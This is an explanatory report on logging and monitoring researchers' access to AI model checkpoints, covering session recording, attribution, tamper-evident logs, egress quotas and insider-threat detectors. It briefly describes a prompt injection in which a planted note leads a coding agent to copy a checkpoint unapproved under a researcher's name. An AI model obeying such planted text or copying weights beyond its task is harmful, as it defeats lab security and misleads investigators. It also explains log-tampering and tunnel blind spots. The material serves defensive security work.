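Linux offers two main ways to log system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The older is the Linux audit system, which logs events that match an administrator's rules. A lab could, for example, set it to log every attempt to open a file in the checkpoint folder. Newer tools use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the operating-system kernel after Linux has checked that they are safe. These tools can report selected events as they happen.

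Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF* covers commands, disk activity and network connections. In its sample log, a user runs `curl`, a program that fetches data from web addresses. One entry contains the command and the web address. Another, dated a hundredth of a second later, contains the network address that `curl` connected to. Both have the same session ID and process number, so a reviewer can easily match them. The sample network entry doesn't include the amount of data sent, so a reviewer couldn't tell from that entry alone whether the transfer was a web page or a model checkpoint.

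If a role doesn't specify event types, its session recordings include commands and network connections but not disk activity. That default would be a poor fit for weights, because the log wouldn't include Alice's code opening the checkpoint.

Teleport ties these events to an SSH session and warns that commands run by background services may fall outside it. JupyterHub is a background service that starts the notebook server on Alice's behalf, so Teleport may miss what she runs there. A tool that monitors the whole machine, such as Falco, would suit JupyterHub better. Someone with root access can interfere with whichever tool a lab uses. Teleport also advises customers to restrict outgoing network traffic, since a log doesn't stop data from leaving.

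### How much space an hour takes

Broadcom's *Sizing recommendations for PAM session recording storage file system* gives rough storage figures per minute for Broadcom's own access tool, and PrivX gives some per hour. The estimates below for terminals and screens come from these two sources. The others are simple arithmetic, assuming one byte per keystroke and half a kilobyte (about the size of Teleport's sample entries) per web request or system call.

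| What the lab records | Storage for one hour | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes | 0.02 MB | 300 characters a minute without a break |
| Terminal text | 0.3 MB to a few MB | Ordinary SSH work |
| Web requests | 5 MB | 10,000 requests |
| System calls | 2 MB to 2 GB | From one event a second to a thousand |
| Remote desktop | 30 to 100 MB | Administrative work with little animation |
| Web pages as pictures | 60 MB | Ordinary use |
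| Full-screen video | Several GB | Most of the picture keeps changing |

The range for system calls is wide because software makes so many of them. Importing a large Python library can open thousands of files before the researcher has done any work. A lab would need to limit the log to certain folders and kinds of event, which would also make it easier to read.

Screen recordings take more storage the more the picture changes. Broadcom's support staff made three-minute test recordings on a high-definition screen. A black screen took 71 kilobytes, reading Wikipedia took 3.6 megabytes, and scrolling through photographs took 224 megabytes. A notebook is mostly text with an occasional chart, so a recording of one should be closer in size to the Wikipedia recording than to the photograph recording.

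RAND would allow 100 people to run arbitrary code in a capped environment. If each of them worked six hours a day and screen recording took up 100 megabytes an hour, the lab would collect 60 gigabytes a day, or 15 terabytes in a year of 250 working days. A frontier checkpoint takes up terabytes, so a year of recordings might need no more space than a handful of checkpoints.

The servers could probably keep up as well. Citrix's *Session Recording* gives an example of 5,000 office sessions of 20 megabytes each in an eight-hour day, which comes to only about 28 megabits a second. Finding people to watch the recordings would be much harder for a lab than storing them.

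### Instrumented SSH at NERSC

NERSC, a large supercomputing centre that serves the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, is a good precedent for recording researchers. Its security staff used to catch intruders by watching logins over the network. When SSH encrypted that traffic, they modified the SSH server, which handles the data after decryption. Campbell and Lant (2009) reported that the modified server was already running on all of NERSC's production systems.

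Campbell's *Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation* gives a fuller account from about two years later, when the system covered around 350 machines, 4,000 user accounts and 52,000 logins a day. The modified SSH server passes keystrokes, screen text and connection details to a separate machine, where the intrusion detection program Bro, since renamed Zeek, checks them against the centre's rules. Some rules raise an alarm at a single phrase that a legitimate user would hardly ever type, while others react to a set of commands that look suspicious only in combination. Because recording and analysis are separate, staff can write a new rule and try it on old logs without changing the SSH server.

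To save resources, the system keeps only the first 15 lines or 64 kilobytes of output after each input, whichever comes first. Compiling a large program can fill the screen with thousands of lines, and Campbell judged that the extra output had almost no value.

The recorder added little delay. A set of 13 remote commands took 43.03 seconds with it and 42.78 seconds without it, a difference of about 0.6 percent, and copying files took no measurably longer. If the analysis system fails, the server discards security data and lets the user continue working. Teleport's synchronous mode does the opposite. Letting the user continue suits an open science centre better than a lab that is protecting model weights.

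NERSC used the recordings to identify about three dozen stolen accounts. In one recording, two intruders shared a terminal and typed messages to each other as they worked. They got into 19 machines but never gained administrator rights, and their conversation gave staff an unusually clear idea of how skilled they were. The logs also helped staff with ordinary technical problems.

Campbell acknowledges that there was no control group and calls the evidence anecdotal. It is still decent evidence that text recording can expose outsiders who have stolen a scientist's password, because they tend to type things the scientist wouldn't. It is much weaker evidence that recording would catch a lab's own researchers, who would already have the right tools and permissions and might not need to type anything odd.

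Each major group at NERSC had a say in the project's design and code review, and NERSC told users about it at meetings and by email. In an undated notice, NERSC warns users that it records most of their keystrokes and whatever its systems display on their screens. It also warns that the recordings may include passwords, because filtering is never completely reliable. If a user logs in to another institution from a NERSC machine, NERSC records that session too.

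### When NIST would switch recording on

NERSC records everyone all the time, but the US standards agency NIST is more cautious. Its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of measures that organisations can choose from, includes one called Session Audit. An organisation that adopts it must be able to record, view, hear or log the content of chosen users' sessions in circumstances it defines beforehand. It must also consult lawyers and follow the applicable laws and policies.

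NIST treats session audit as an addition to ordinary event logging. Because session audit can slow systems down, NIST expects organisations to switch it on only in well-defined situations, and the only example it gives is when a particular person is under suspicion. NIST also asks organisations to consider what the recordings might reveal about people's private lives. It gives them the option of starting the recording when the system starts, so that nobody can tamper with the beginning.

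This control is far from universal, even for government data. FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, has three baselines, or standard sets of required controls. Its *Audit and Accountability (AU)* includes event logging in all three baselines and session audit in none. A cloud service can therefore meet even the strictest baseline without being able to replay a user's session.

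A lab could reasonably define opening model weights as the situation that starts a recording. That would fit the wording of the control and leave most of a researcher's day unrecorded. NIST's concern about performance matters less for text, given NERSC's 0.6 percent figure, although screen recording and heavy system-call logging could slow systems more. The privacy concern remains, because NIST's example involves one suspect, while this rule would record every researcher who opens the weights.

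### Why notebooks fit badly

PAM recorders work best when the user types commands into a terminal and the results appear there. If Alice starts a notebook server from a recorded terminal, the recording will contain the command that started it and perhaps the server's log lines. The rest of her work goes through the browser, so she could spend six hours examining a checkpoint and add almost nothing to the recording.

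A researcher's browser traffic may also run through an encrypted tunnel. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (Thomas, Kandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how people reach notebooks at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Many started them from the command line with the default settings, which left the traffic unencrypted. The centre encouraged them to use an SSH tunnel, which carries the browser's traffic inside an SSH connection. If the machine running the notebook can't be reached from outside, the user needs another tunnel through an intermediate machine.

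An encrypted tunnel protects researchers' work from eavesdroppers but also hides it from many session recorders. AWS states that Session Manager can't log sessions that use SSH or port forwarding, the technique behind such tunnels, because it only carries the encrypted data. Session Manager can still report that the connection took place. NERSC's recorder similarly logs each request to set up a tunnel but not the data inside. Campbell thought capturing that data would be possible but perhaps not practical. Such tunnels were already common in November 2010, when some NERSC users had more than 50 channels open in one SSH session, mostly for web browsing.

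Notebook sessions also lack a clear end. When Alice's credential expires, the PAM tool closes her connection and finishes the recording, but the notebook kernel usually keeps running, with the weights still in memory and perhaps a cell still executing. To prevent this, a lab would have to shut down the kernel when access expired, and researchers would lose anything they hadn't saved.

Terminal and system-call recorders capture almost nothing of the most important steps in a notebook session, such as comparing a model's layers or overwriting its activations, because those steps happen in memory.

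### Gateway, remote browser or compute node

**At the gateway**, a recorder that understands Jupyter's messages could save Alice's code and its output as searchable text. It would need to sit where the traffic is readable, as it is behind the proxy in San Diego's service, which receives encrypted traffic from the browser and forwards it unencrypted over a trusted internal network. Thomas and colleagues built the proxy for convenience and security, not for recording, but it gives researchers a reason to use a route that a lab could monitor. They found that users who had to secure their notebooks by hand kept doing "the easy insecure thing".

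Teleport considers recording at a gateway less secure than recording on the destination machine, because an attacker who gets into the gateway could read everyone's decrypted traffic. A gateway also records only the traffic that passes through it, so the lab would have to close the other routes to the notebook.

**With a remote browser**, the browser runs on a server the lab controls. Alice's laptop receives pictures of the page and sends back her clicks and key presses. The encrypted connection to the notebook ends inside that server, so a recorder there can capture the page whatever protocol the notebook uses. Broadcom treats recordings of web portals as graphical, like those of remote desktops. The lab could block downloads and copying to the laptop, which would bring this setup closer to RAND's limits on output. But the recordings would be hard to search, typing might lag, and the notebook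 kernel could still send data elsewhere unless the lab restricted its network access.

A system-call recorder on the compute node, the machine where the notebook kernel runs, can capture the checkpoint being opened and any outgoing connections. It works whether a researcher connects through a proxy, a tunnel or a terminal. It can't record the researcher's reasons or most of their calculations. The lab would need to install it on every machine where a notebook might run and keep researchers from gaining root access there.

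A lab that can run two recorders would probably do best with one at the gateway and one on the compute node. The gateway recorder would capture Alice's three lines of code and the two figures, and the node recorder would show that her process opened `step90000.pt`. To combine the two records, the lab would have to match a gateway login to a process number on the node and prove that both belonged to Alice.

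## Tying each record to a person and protecting it from alteration

An investigator can rely on a log entry only if it identifies the person who acted and nobody has changed it since. Ordinary logs often guarantee neither. When one program hands work to another, the second may run it under its own account, so the log may show that account instead of the person's. The log also sits on a machine whose administrator may be able to alter it.

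### One checkpoint read, four layers

Suppose Alice wants to scan every checkpoint from run 7 for oversized weights. The scan will take hours, so she writes it in her notebook, submits it as a scheduled job and goes home. The job starts at 2 a.m., when chips are free. The table shows her request passing through four layers, with invented details.

| Layer | Typical log entry | The same entry with a session identifier |
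|---|---|---|
| Login | `alice` logged in, 10:00 | `alice`, session `5c1e` |
| Notebook server | `alice` started a notebook kernel, 10:02 | `alice`, session `5c1e` |
| Scheduled job | `svc-jobs` started job 4417, 02:00 | `svc-jobs` for `alice`, session `5c1e` |
| Storage service | `research-read` opened `step90000.pt`, 02:04 | `research-read` for `alice`, session `5c1e`, job 4417 |

In the middle column, Alice's name is lost when the scheduler takes over. The scheduler runs everyone's jobs under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and the storage service receives only the name of the job's role. If 40 researchers share that role, the storage log shows only that one of their jobs probably read the checkpoint. An investigator could look for jobs running at 2:04 a.m., but a busy cluster would have many.

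Administrators of SageMaker Studio, AWS's cloud notebook service, frequently give a whole data science team one role because its members need similar permissions, according to AWS's *Now track user identity for API calls from Amazon SageMaker Studio* (2022). In a sample log entry from an AWS support page, the session name is "SageMaker", whichever notebook machine made the request. Giving each researcher a separate role would solve the problem, as AWS's *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity* points out, but somebody then has to maintain all those roles.

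The alternative is to keep the shared role and attach the person's name to it. AWS does this with a field called `sourceIdentity`. Red Canary, a security company, tested whether the field persists by setting it to "followMe" and switching roles twice. The value carries over to every later session the user creates, so an investigator can trace the last action back to the first login.

The feature is off by default. AWS's *Turn on sourceIdentity in CloudTrail logs for SageMaker AI Studio Classic* lists what an administrator has to do first. The administrator has to stop every running application in the group of users, so researchers would lose any models they had in memory. Every role that passes work to another role also needs permission to pass the name along. If a role lacks that permission, the request to create a job fails, which is annoying for the researcher but better for the lab than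 a job that runs anonymously. AWS also tells administrators to make sure that users can't change the settings.

`sourceIdentity` contains a user's profile name, so it connects the 2 a.m. read to Alice but not to a particular session. A lab would want to add a session identifier, such as `5c1e`, so that an investigator could find the recording of the session in which Alice wrote the job. The login system or gateway should create the identifier, and later layers should reject any value that a user's code supplies. The identifier would also let the investigator match a gateway recording to a process on the compute node, if the software that starts the notebook kernel passes it on.

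Even when the names in the records link up perfectly, they identify only an account. After Alice logs in, her programs prove that she has done so by presenting a token, a piece of data that stands in for her password, and anyone who steals the token can act as her. NIST (2026) published final guidelines in September on protecting such tokens. Good attribution makes a theft worse for Alice, because the thief's actions would be recorded under her name at every layer. Investigators would still need to check whether she was the person using the token.

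### Coding agents under a researcher's name

AI coding agents can also act through a researcher's account. Alice might ask an agent in her notebook to find which layers changed after step 90,000. The agent, a language model connected to tools, writes code, runs it, reads the results and decides what to try next, perhaps for an hour. If it uses her credentials and copies a checkpoint to a scratch folder to speed up its work, the logs will show that Alice copied the weights.

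A researcher may then have to answer for a copy she never requested, or she can falsely blame the agent for one she did request. Goli (2026) writes in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* that security teams know what an agent is allowed to do, but questions whether they can prove what it did.

To separate the two, the log needs a different actor for each and a link between them. It might look like this:

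```
session=5c1e actor=alice              typed "Find the layers that changed after step 90000"
session=5c1e actor=agent-19 for=alice read  notes/run7.md
session=5c1e actor=agent-19 for=alice ran   cp step90000.pt /scratch/   approval=automatic
```

The first line records what Alice asked for, which didn't include a copy. The last line shows that the agent ran the command and that nobody approved it by hand. If Alice had clicked "approve", the log should also have recorded what was on her screen at the time. An investigator may need to judge how carefully she reviewed the command, since someone who approves hundreds of commands in an afternoon probably isn't reading them all.

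The middle line matters because agents can take instructions from what they read. If somebody had planted a sentence in the notes file telling agents to copy checkpoints, an attack called prompt injection, the command would have come from neither Alice nor the agent's own plan. An investigator could not discover this from a log that left out the agent's inputs.

These labels are unreliable if Alice and the agent can use each other's credentials. The lab should run the agent under its own operating-system account, with a credential that Alice can't read, so that system-call logs also distinguish the two. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as the signature of its current code and model. The system would check these facts every time the agent takes a critical action. An investigator could then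 tell which version of the agent acted, which is useful for software that changes every few weeks.

If an AI lab's agents use models on its own servers, the lab can compare the commands the model proposed with the ones that ran on the compute node. Those servers receive every prompt and send back every proposed command, and Alice doesn't control them. A command that carries the agent's label but matches nothing the model proposed would need an explanation. Some mismatches would be innocent, because agents write scripts, and a script can start programs that the model never mentioned.

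Some ambiguity will remain about whether to attribute code to Alice or the agent. Alice can copy the agent's suggestion into a cell and run it herself, or edit one line of a script that the agent wrote. The log could record who wrote a cell separately from who ran it, but after an afternoon of shared editing, a cell may have no clear author.

### Standards for agent identity

Standards bodies are still in the early stages of working on this. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a NIST project on agents inside organisations. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to a specific user, and log the agent's actions under its own identity. They also want to track where prompts and other inputs came from.

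Two of the questions the paper puts to the public, and does not answer, are central for a lab. One is how agents could log their actions and intent in a form that nobody can secretly alter. The other is how to tie an agent's action to a human's authorisation so firmly that neither can be disputed later.

It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Kotz, writing for a US cybersecurity policy centre, summarised the comments of two industry coalitions, which called for durable logs with a clear line between human intent and agent execution. NIST has since argued that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and a resource hub, while the project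 description is still to come. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for what the concept paper called AI.)

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, held a session on agent delegation and traceability at its recent San Francisco meeting. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the session discussed the distinction between a piece of software and one running copy of it, which existing standards have often blurred. A lab's logs should identify both, because an entry that names only the coding agent doesn't help much when 300 copies were running that night. Agents also start subagents to handle parts of a task, so each entry should identify the parent, allowing the chain to be traced back to Alice.

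Flanagan worries that linking agents to people will let outsiders work out what someone was trying to do, including things that person would rather keep from an employer. Inside a lab, making that link is the whole purpose, and the prompts will reveal far more about a researcher's thinking than a list of opened files would.

Anthropic plans to keep central records on its staff and its AI systems, but these records will be hard to interpret wherever an agent and a researcher share an account.

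### Append-only storage and a three-entry hash chain

Recording the correct name doesn't help if someone can edit it afterwards. The simplest protection is append-only storage, which RAND calls for at SL2 and above. The storage service offers no command to change an entry, or to delete it before a set date. But this restriction usually exists only in software, and whoever administers the software may be able to change it.

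A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable, but doesn't prevent them. It uses a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. Each log entry gets a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

In a toy version with small numbers, the chain starts from 11. The system computes each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the number of gigabytes in the new entry, and keeping the last two digits.

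| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint | If someone changes 75 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice read 80 GB | 7 × 11 + 80 = 157 | 57 | 57 |
| 2. Alice sent 75 GB outside | 7 × 57 + 75 = 474 | 74 | 04 |
| 3. Alice saved 3 GB | 7 × 74 + 3 = 521 | 21 | 31 |

Suppose someone edits the second entry so that Alice appears to have sent only 5 gigabytes. Anyone who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets 04, but the log contains 74. The editor could replace the 74 with 04, but then the third fingerprint should be 31, and the log contains 21. To hide the edit, the editor has to recalculate every later fingerprint in the chain as well.

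The toy rule is too weak for real use because it has only 100 possible fingerprints, and changing 75 to 175 would leave the chain intact. A real hash function, such as SHA-256, covers every character of the entry and has so many possible fingerprints that nobody can feasibly find a second entry with the same one.

But even a real chain has two weaknesses. First, someone who alters an entry can use a computer to quickly recalculate the fingerprints that follow, even in a long chain, and the rewritten log will be consistent. Second, someone can delete the newest entries, which are the ones a thief would most want to remove. If the third entry is deleted, the first two still have the correct fingerprints, 57 and 74, and nothing in them shows that a third existed.

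An outside witness lets a lab detect both kinds of tampering. The recorder regularly sends the number of entries and the latest fingerprint, perhaps every minute, to a machine that somebody else controls. If the witness has "3 entries, 21", a log with two entries fails the check, and so does one that ends in 31. The witness doesn't receive the entries, so it can't leak them. Anything written since the last report can still be changed or deleted without detection, so a lab should keep the interval short.

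### Forward-secure logs

Someone who gains root access to a compute node could take over the recorder there. In January 1998, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a way to protect entries written before an attacker captures the machine, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. Their method takes little computation. The attacker can't read the earlier entries, and can't alter or destroy them without detection.

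Their method adds a secret key to the chain and keeps changing it. The patent on the method, *Event auditing system*, describes the main steps, which come to roughly this:

```
tag(n)   = keyed fingerprint of entry n and tag(n-1), made with key(n)
key(n+1) = hash of key(n)
```

Before logging starts, the recorder and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on the first key. The recorder uses this key to tag the first entry, hashes the key to get the second one, and erases the old key. It repeats these steps for every entry.

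Suppose an intruder takes over the recorder just after the third entry, when only the fourth key is in memory. Changing the second entry would require a new tag made with the second key, which no longer exists on that machine. The intruder can't calculate it from the fourth key because hash functions work in only one direction. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can calculate all the others and check every tag.

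Cryptographers call this forward security. It also makes the end of the log harder to cut off. An intruder who deletes the third entry can't write a valid replacement, because that would require the third key. They could still leave the log ending after the second entry. To make such a gap noticeable, the recorder should write an entry at regular intervals, even when nothing is happening.

The method protects only entries written before someone takes control of the recorder. After that, they have the current key and can write whatever they like. If a researcher gains root access to a lab machine, the earlier entries remain good evidence, perhaps including the ones that show how the researcher gained it, but later entries from that machine prove very little.

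The trusted machine is a weak point too, because anyone with the first key can calculate every later one and forge the whole log. Later designs use public-key signatures, which let people check entries without being able to create them. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2012), in *BAF and FI-BAF*, developed schemes of this kind for machines with little computing power, because earlier public-key methods required a lot of computation. A lab whose servers can train a frontier model probably doesn't need to worry much about the extra computation.

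### Log protection in hardware

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software to protect monitoring logs and calls for logs that nobody can edit "at the hardware level". Its example is a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, leading to a separate network with no other connections. One design is an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other.

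With this setup, an intruder who controls every machine on the research network can't reach the entries that have already left it. The intruder can send false entries from then on, but they will come after the genuine ones.

The receiving side of a one-way link can't request a lost entry again, so the recorder should number its entries, and ideally chain them, to reveal any that go missing. The link also requires reviewers to work inside the isolated network or carry results out under strict rules.

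The diode does not protect the logs from the people on the receiving side who run the machines, replace failed disks and decide when to delete old records.

### Logging the log administrators

An administrator can leave serious gaps in the log without editing any entries. They can switch off recording for one user, remove a folder from the list of monitored files, or cut the retention period from a year to a week. A hash chain would still pass every check, because the remaining entries are genuine and the missing ones were either never written or expired on schedule.

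Labs need to log every change to the logging system, with the reason and the name of the person who made it. Administrators' sessions should go through the same gateway as everyone else's, and the records should be stored where those administrators can't alter them.

The usual principle is separation of duties, which means dividing a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it alone. No one who can open weights should also administer the recorder. A different group, such as internal audit, can run the witness and hold the first key of a forward-secure log. Two people would then usually have to collude to steal a checkpoint and hide the evidence.

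Whoever administers the second log could alter it too, and a third log would have the same problem. A lab can avoid this by having two teams hold each other's records, so that each would need the other's help to hide something. This requires enough staff to divide the work, which a lab would have if it met RAND's SL3 benchmark of a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger. A start-up with three security engineers would have to give some of these jobs to an outside firm.

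Several of RAND's rules for the software around the weights would also suit the recorder. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and there must be no way to bypass the approval, such as a forced update. The lab also keeps a read-only reference copy of security software and frequently compares it with the running version, which would expose a recorder that someone had secretly modified. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the weight interface takes effect, to guard against an attacker who controls several employees' devices and uses them to propose and approve a change while the employees are asleep.

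RAND also recommends that labs at SL4 run several monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. Hiding these systems makes them harder for a researcher to work around, but it also means that only a handful of security staff would notice if one stopped recording.

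## Telling checkpoint debugging from theft

Even if a lab ties every record to the right person and protects it from editing, a reviewer or a program still has to judge from the records whether a session was a theft. This is difficult because debugging and copying begin the same way, and because honest sessions vastly outnumber thefts.

### Two sessions side by side

Suppose Alice spends a day comparing the checkpoints from just before and just after the loss jump in run 7. Each takes up 1 TB, and she finishes with some figures and a few charts. On another day, someone with a valid account copies a checkpoint out of the lab. The two sessions might leave these records (the numbers are invented):

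| Signal | Debugging | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Volume read | 2 TB, from two checkpoints | 1 TB, from one checkpoint |
| Data leaving the lab | 5 MB of figures and charts | 250 GB |
| Destination | Alice's browser, through the lab's gateway | An outside storage service that nobody at the lab has used before |
| Timing | 10:00 a.m. to 4:30 p.m. | 1:00 a.m. to 5:00 a.m. |
| Relation to assigned work | Her team asked her to explain the jump | The account's owner has no task involving run 7 |

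A real theft may match honest work in some rows. The volume read is misleading here because Alice read twice as much as the thief, and her overnight scan of every checkpoint in the run would have read far more.

The time of access is weak evidence in an AI lab because training runs fail at night, scheduled jobs like Alice's scan often run then, and a thief can work during normal working hours.

Checking access against assigned work is more useful, since most researchers have no reason to open most checkpoints. But people help colleagues with models they aren't assigned to, and task lists go out of date. The check also won't reveal theft by a researcher who works on the stolen model, because they have a legitimate reason to open it.

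### Why the first steps look alike

A researcher debugging a checkpoint and someone planning to steal it both log in, get approval, start a notebook kernel and load the checkpoint into memory. Up to this point, their code could be identical, including the `torch.load` line. Nothing has gone wrong yet in either session, so no detector could reliably tell them apart, however detailed its records.

The next steps in debugging and theft can also look alike. Someone debugging a model might save a suspicious layer to examine later, copy a checkpoint to a faster disk, or save a smaller version that fits on fewer chips. Each step writes weights to a new file, using the same functions a thief would use.

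The code in a notebook cell is a poor guide to whether a researcher is debugging a checkpoint or stealing it. An alarm for every cell that saves weights would flag a lot of ordinary research, while one for particular commands would miss the many other ways to do the same thing. The cell may also not show where the weights are going, because the destination can be set in a settings file or in a function from another file.

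Code is still useful for investigating an alarm. If a large transfer triggers one, an investigator can read the cells that led up to it and may quickly find an innocent explanation.

### Following the data out

Stealing weights requires moving them somewhere the lab doesn't control, while debugging a checkpoint doesn't. This makes egress the best single signal. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever method they use. For the same reason, a lab that measures egress doesn't have to anticipate the thief's method.

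Debugging also sends out much less data than theft, because it reduces terabytes of weights to averages, charts and a written explanation. In the example, the thief sent out 50,000 times as much data as Alice.

Some legitimate research produces large files, though. Suppose a researcher records activations for 600 sentences of 20 tokens each, and each layer produces 10,000 numbers per token at two bytes each. The recordings take up 240 MB for one layer and 24 GB for a model with 100 layers. These files can normally stay on the lab's own storage, so a detector should measure the data leaving the lab rather than everything a notebook writes.

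When the volume of a transfer is ambiguous, its destination helps distinguish debugging from theft. A 250 GB transfer to the lab's second data centre with an approved request is routine, but the same transfer to an unfamiliar address needs an explanation. A lab can list its approved destinations in advance because it needs fairly few, whereas it could never list all acceptable code.

A legitimate transfer can still go to a new destination, for example when a team starts using another cloud provider. Network records also miss data that leaves on a physical device, so they must be paired with controls like RAND's ban on unauthorised devices.

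The main weakness of egress as a signal is that it comes late. At one gigabit a second, transferring 250 GB out takes about 33 minutes. An alarm that someone reads the next morning would help the investigation but wouldn't stop the theft. For the signal to prevent theft, a lab has to slow or block transfers automatically.

### RAND's quotas in numbers

The capped-output environment that RAND proposes for SL3 slows transfers. RAND gives the example of a server that returns at most 400 KB an hour.

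RAND equates this with "about 100 bits per second", which looks like a mistake, because the rate works out to 111 *bytes* per second, or nearly 900 bits. A limit of 100 bits per second would give researchers only 45 KB an hour, about enough for one small chart.

RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher and a hard limit on the number of accounts, such as 50. To see how much protection this gives, take a 1 TB checkpoint that uses 16 bits per weight. Models often still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, so RAND advises labs to assume a thief would steal the smaller version.

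```
smaller version   1 TB × 4/16            = 250 GB
one account       250 GB ÷ 1 GB a month  = 250 months
50 accounts       250 GB ÷ 50 GB a month = 5 months
```

One person staying within the quota would need almost 21 years to copy the model, by which time it would be worthless, but fifty accounts together could do it in five months without any of them exceeding its quota. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder might control many accounts. A lab therefore has to track the total across all users as well as each person's share, and RAND asks for anomaly detection at both levels.

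RAND's example figures conflict for a model of this size. Its annual cap of 1 percent of the size of the weights would allow 10 GB, but a single researcher using a full quota would take out 12 GB a year, and 50 would take out 600 GB. To stay under the cap, 50 researchers could take out only about 17 MB a month each. That is plenty for charts and tables but too little for even one layer of the activations described above.

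The five-month estimate is also optimistic. RAND warns that a fraction of a model, perhaps a quarter, might have dangerous capabilities, and that people will probably find more ways to shrink models. It recommends assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. For this checkpoint that means 100 GB, which 50 accounts could take out in two months. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) has since reported shrinking a small model 16-fold with little loss of performance, so ten times should be the minimum margin.

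### How anomaly detection works

A quota limits the damage, but a lab also wants to find out who is trying to steal. A lab that has had no thefts has no examples of its own to train a detector on, so most research on insiders uses anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it.

The software first turns the logs into numbers for each researcher and day, such as the gigabytes read, the gigabytes sent out, the number of new destinations and the hours worked. It then builds a model of normal days from past records and scores each new day by how badly it fits. Scores above a threshold raise an alarm.

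*Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) trains a neural network to compress and reconstruct a period of normal activity. The network reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large error suggests something unusual. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) hides one action at a time, such as a login or a file being opened, from a sequence. Its network estimates the probability of the hidden action from the others, and improbable actions are flagged.

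A lower alert threshold catches more thefts but also flags more innocent people. Unusual activity usually has an innocent explanation, such as a researcher's first week on a new project.

### Results on the CERT datasets

Companies rarely share records of their employees' activity, so researchers mostly test these detectors on the CERT datasets from Carnegie Mellon University. These contain simulated logs of logins, files, emails, web visits and removable devices at an invented company. The designers added malicious activity by hand, so every action has a known label.

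*Insight-LLM* (2025) gives the size of two versions of the dataset. Release 4.2 has 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious, and about 33 million actions. Release 5.2 has 2,000 employees, 99 of them malicious, and about 80 million actions. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes release 4.2 as "dense", meaning it has unusually many insiders. Seven percent of its employees are malicious, a much higher share than a real lab is likely to have.

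Yumlembam and colleagues detected all the malicious activity in release 5.2, with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. On release 6.2, which is harder, they detected 80 percent, with a false-positive rate of 15 percent. If the 5 percent rate held for all of release 5.2, it would produce about 4 million false positives, or more than 7,000 a day.

Beadles and Cain show how a good score can hide this problem. ROC-AUC, a common measure, is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious case higher than a random innocent one. For one type of attack in release 5.2, their detector reached 0.98 out of 1, yet only about 23 percent of its alerts were real. Their test used the insiders' own activity before, during and after the attacks. In a whole company, where most people never attack, the share of real alerts would presumably be lower.

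A second detector, which covered only the scenarios with short attacks, did much better on the same type. But when Beadles and Cain added a modest amount of other employees' normal activity, its score on a stricter measure that accounts for false alarms fell from 0.75 to 0.57. The score for long attacks hardly changed. Normal activity can therefore hide short attacks, which is a problem for a lab because copying a checkpoint could take less than an hour.

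Accuracy, the share of cases that a detector labels correctly, is even less informative. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) examined part of release 4.2, in which 966 of 76,622 daily user records were malicious. A program that never raised an alarm would be almost 99 percent accurate on these records.

Mistakes in testing can also inflate results. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns against splitting records at random between training and testing, because the detector then learns from events that happened after the ones it is tested on. According to the same source, the most common defect in the field is creating extra versions of the rare attack examples before the split, which puts near-copies of test cases in the training data.

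The biggest limit of the CERT dataset is that its company isn't real. In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked five security experts to rate how realistic samples from several datasets were. CERT averaged 1.78 out of 5, while logs from a competition between real people averaged 4.25. The experts mainly complained that much of CERT's text is random and meaningless, although its daily pattern of activity looks normal.

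Yu and colleagues also used AI agents to simulate three other companies. Four detectors that did well on CERT did worse there, even after training on the new data. When trained on CERT and tested on the new companies, three of the four flagged everything. This suggests that they had learned the quirks of CERT more than the general signs of an insider. The new companies are also simulations, with 20 employees each, so these results don't measure how the detectors would do in a real lab.

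None of these datasets contains model research. CERT has no checkpoints, notebooks or training runs, and it leaves out network traffic and system calls, which would be the most useful logs for protecting weights. Flynt (2026) adds in *OrgForge-IT* that CERT has no records of logins through the central systems that companies now use, or of files being gathered on a machine before they leave it.

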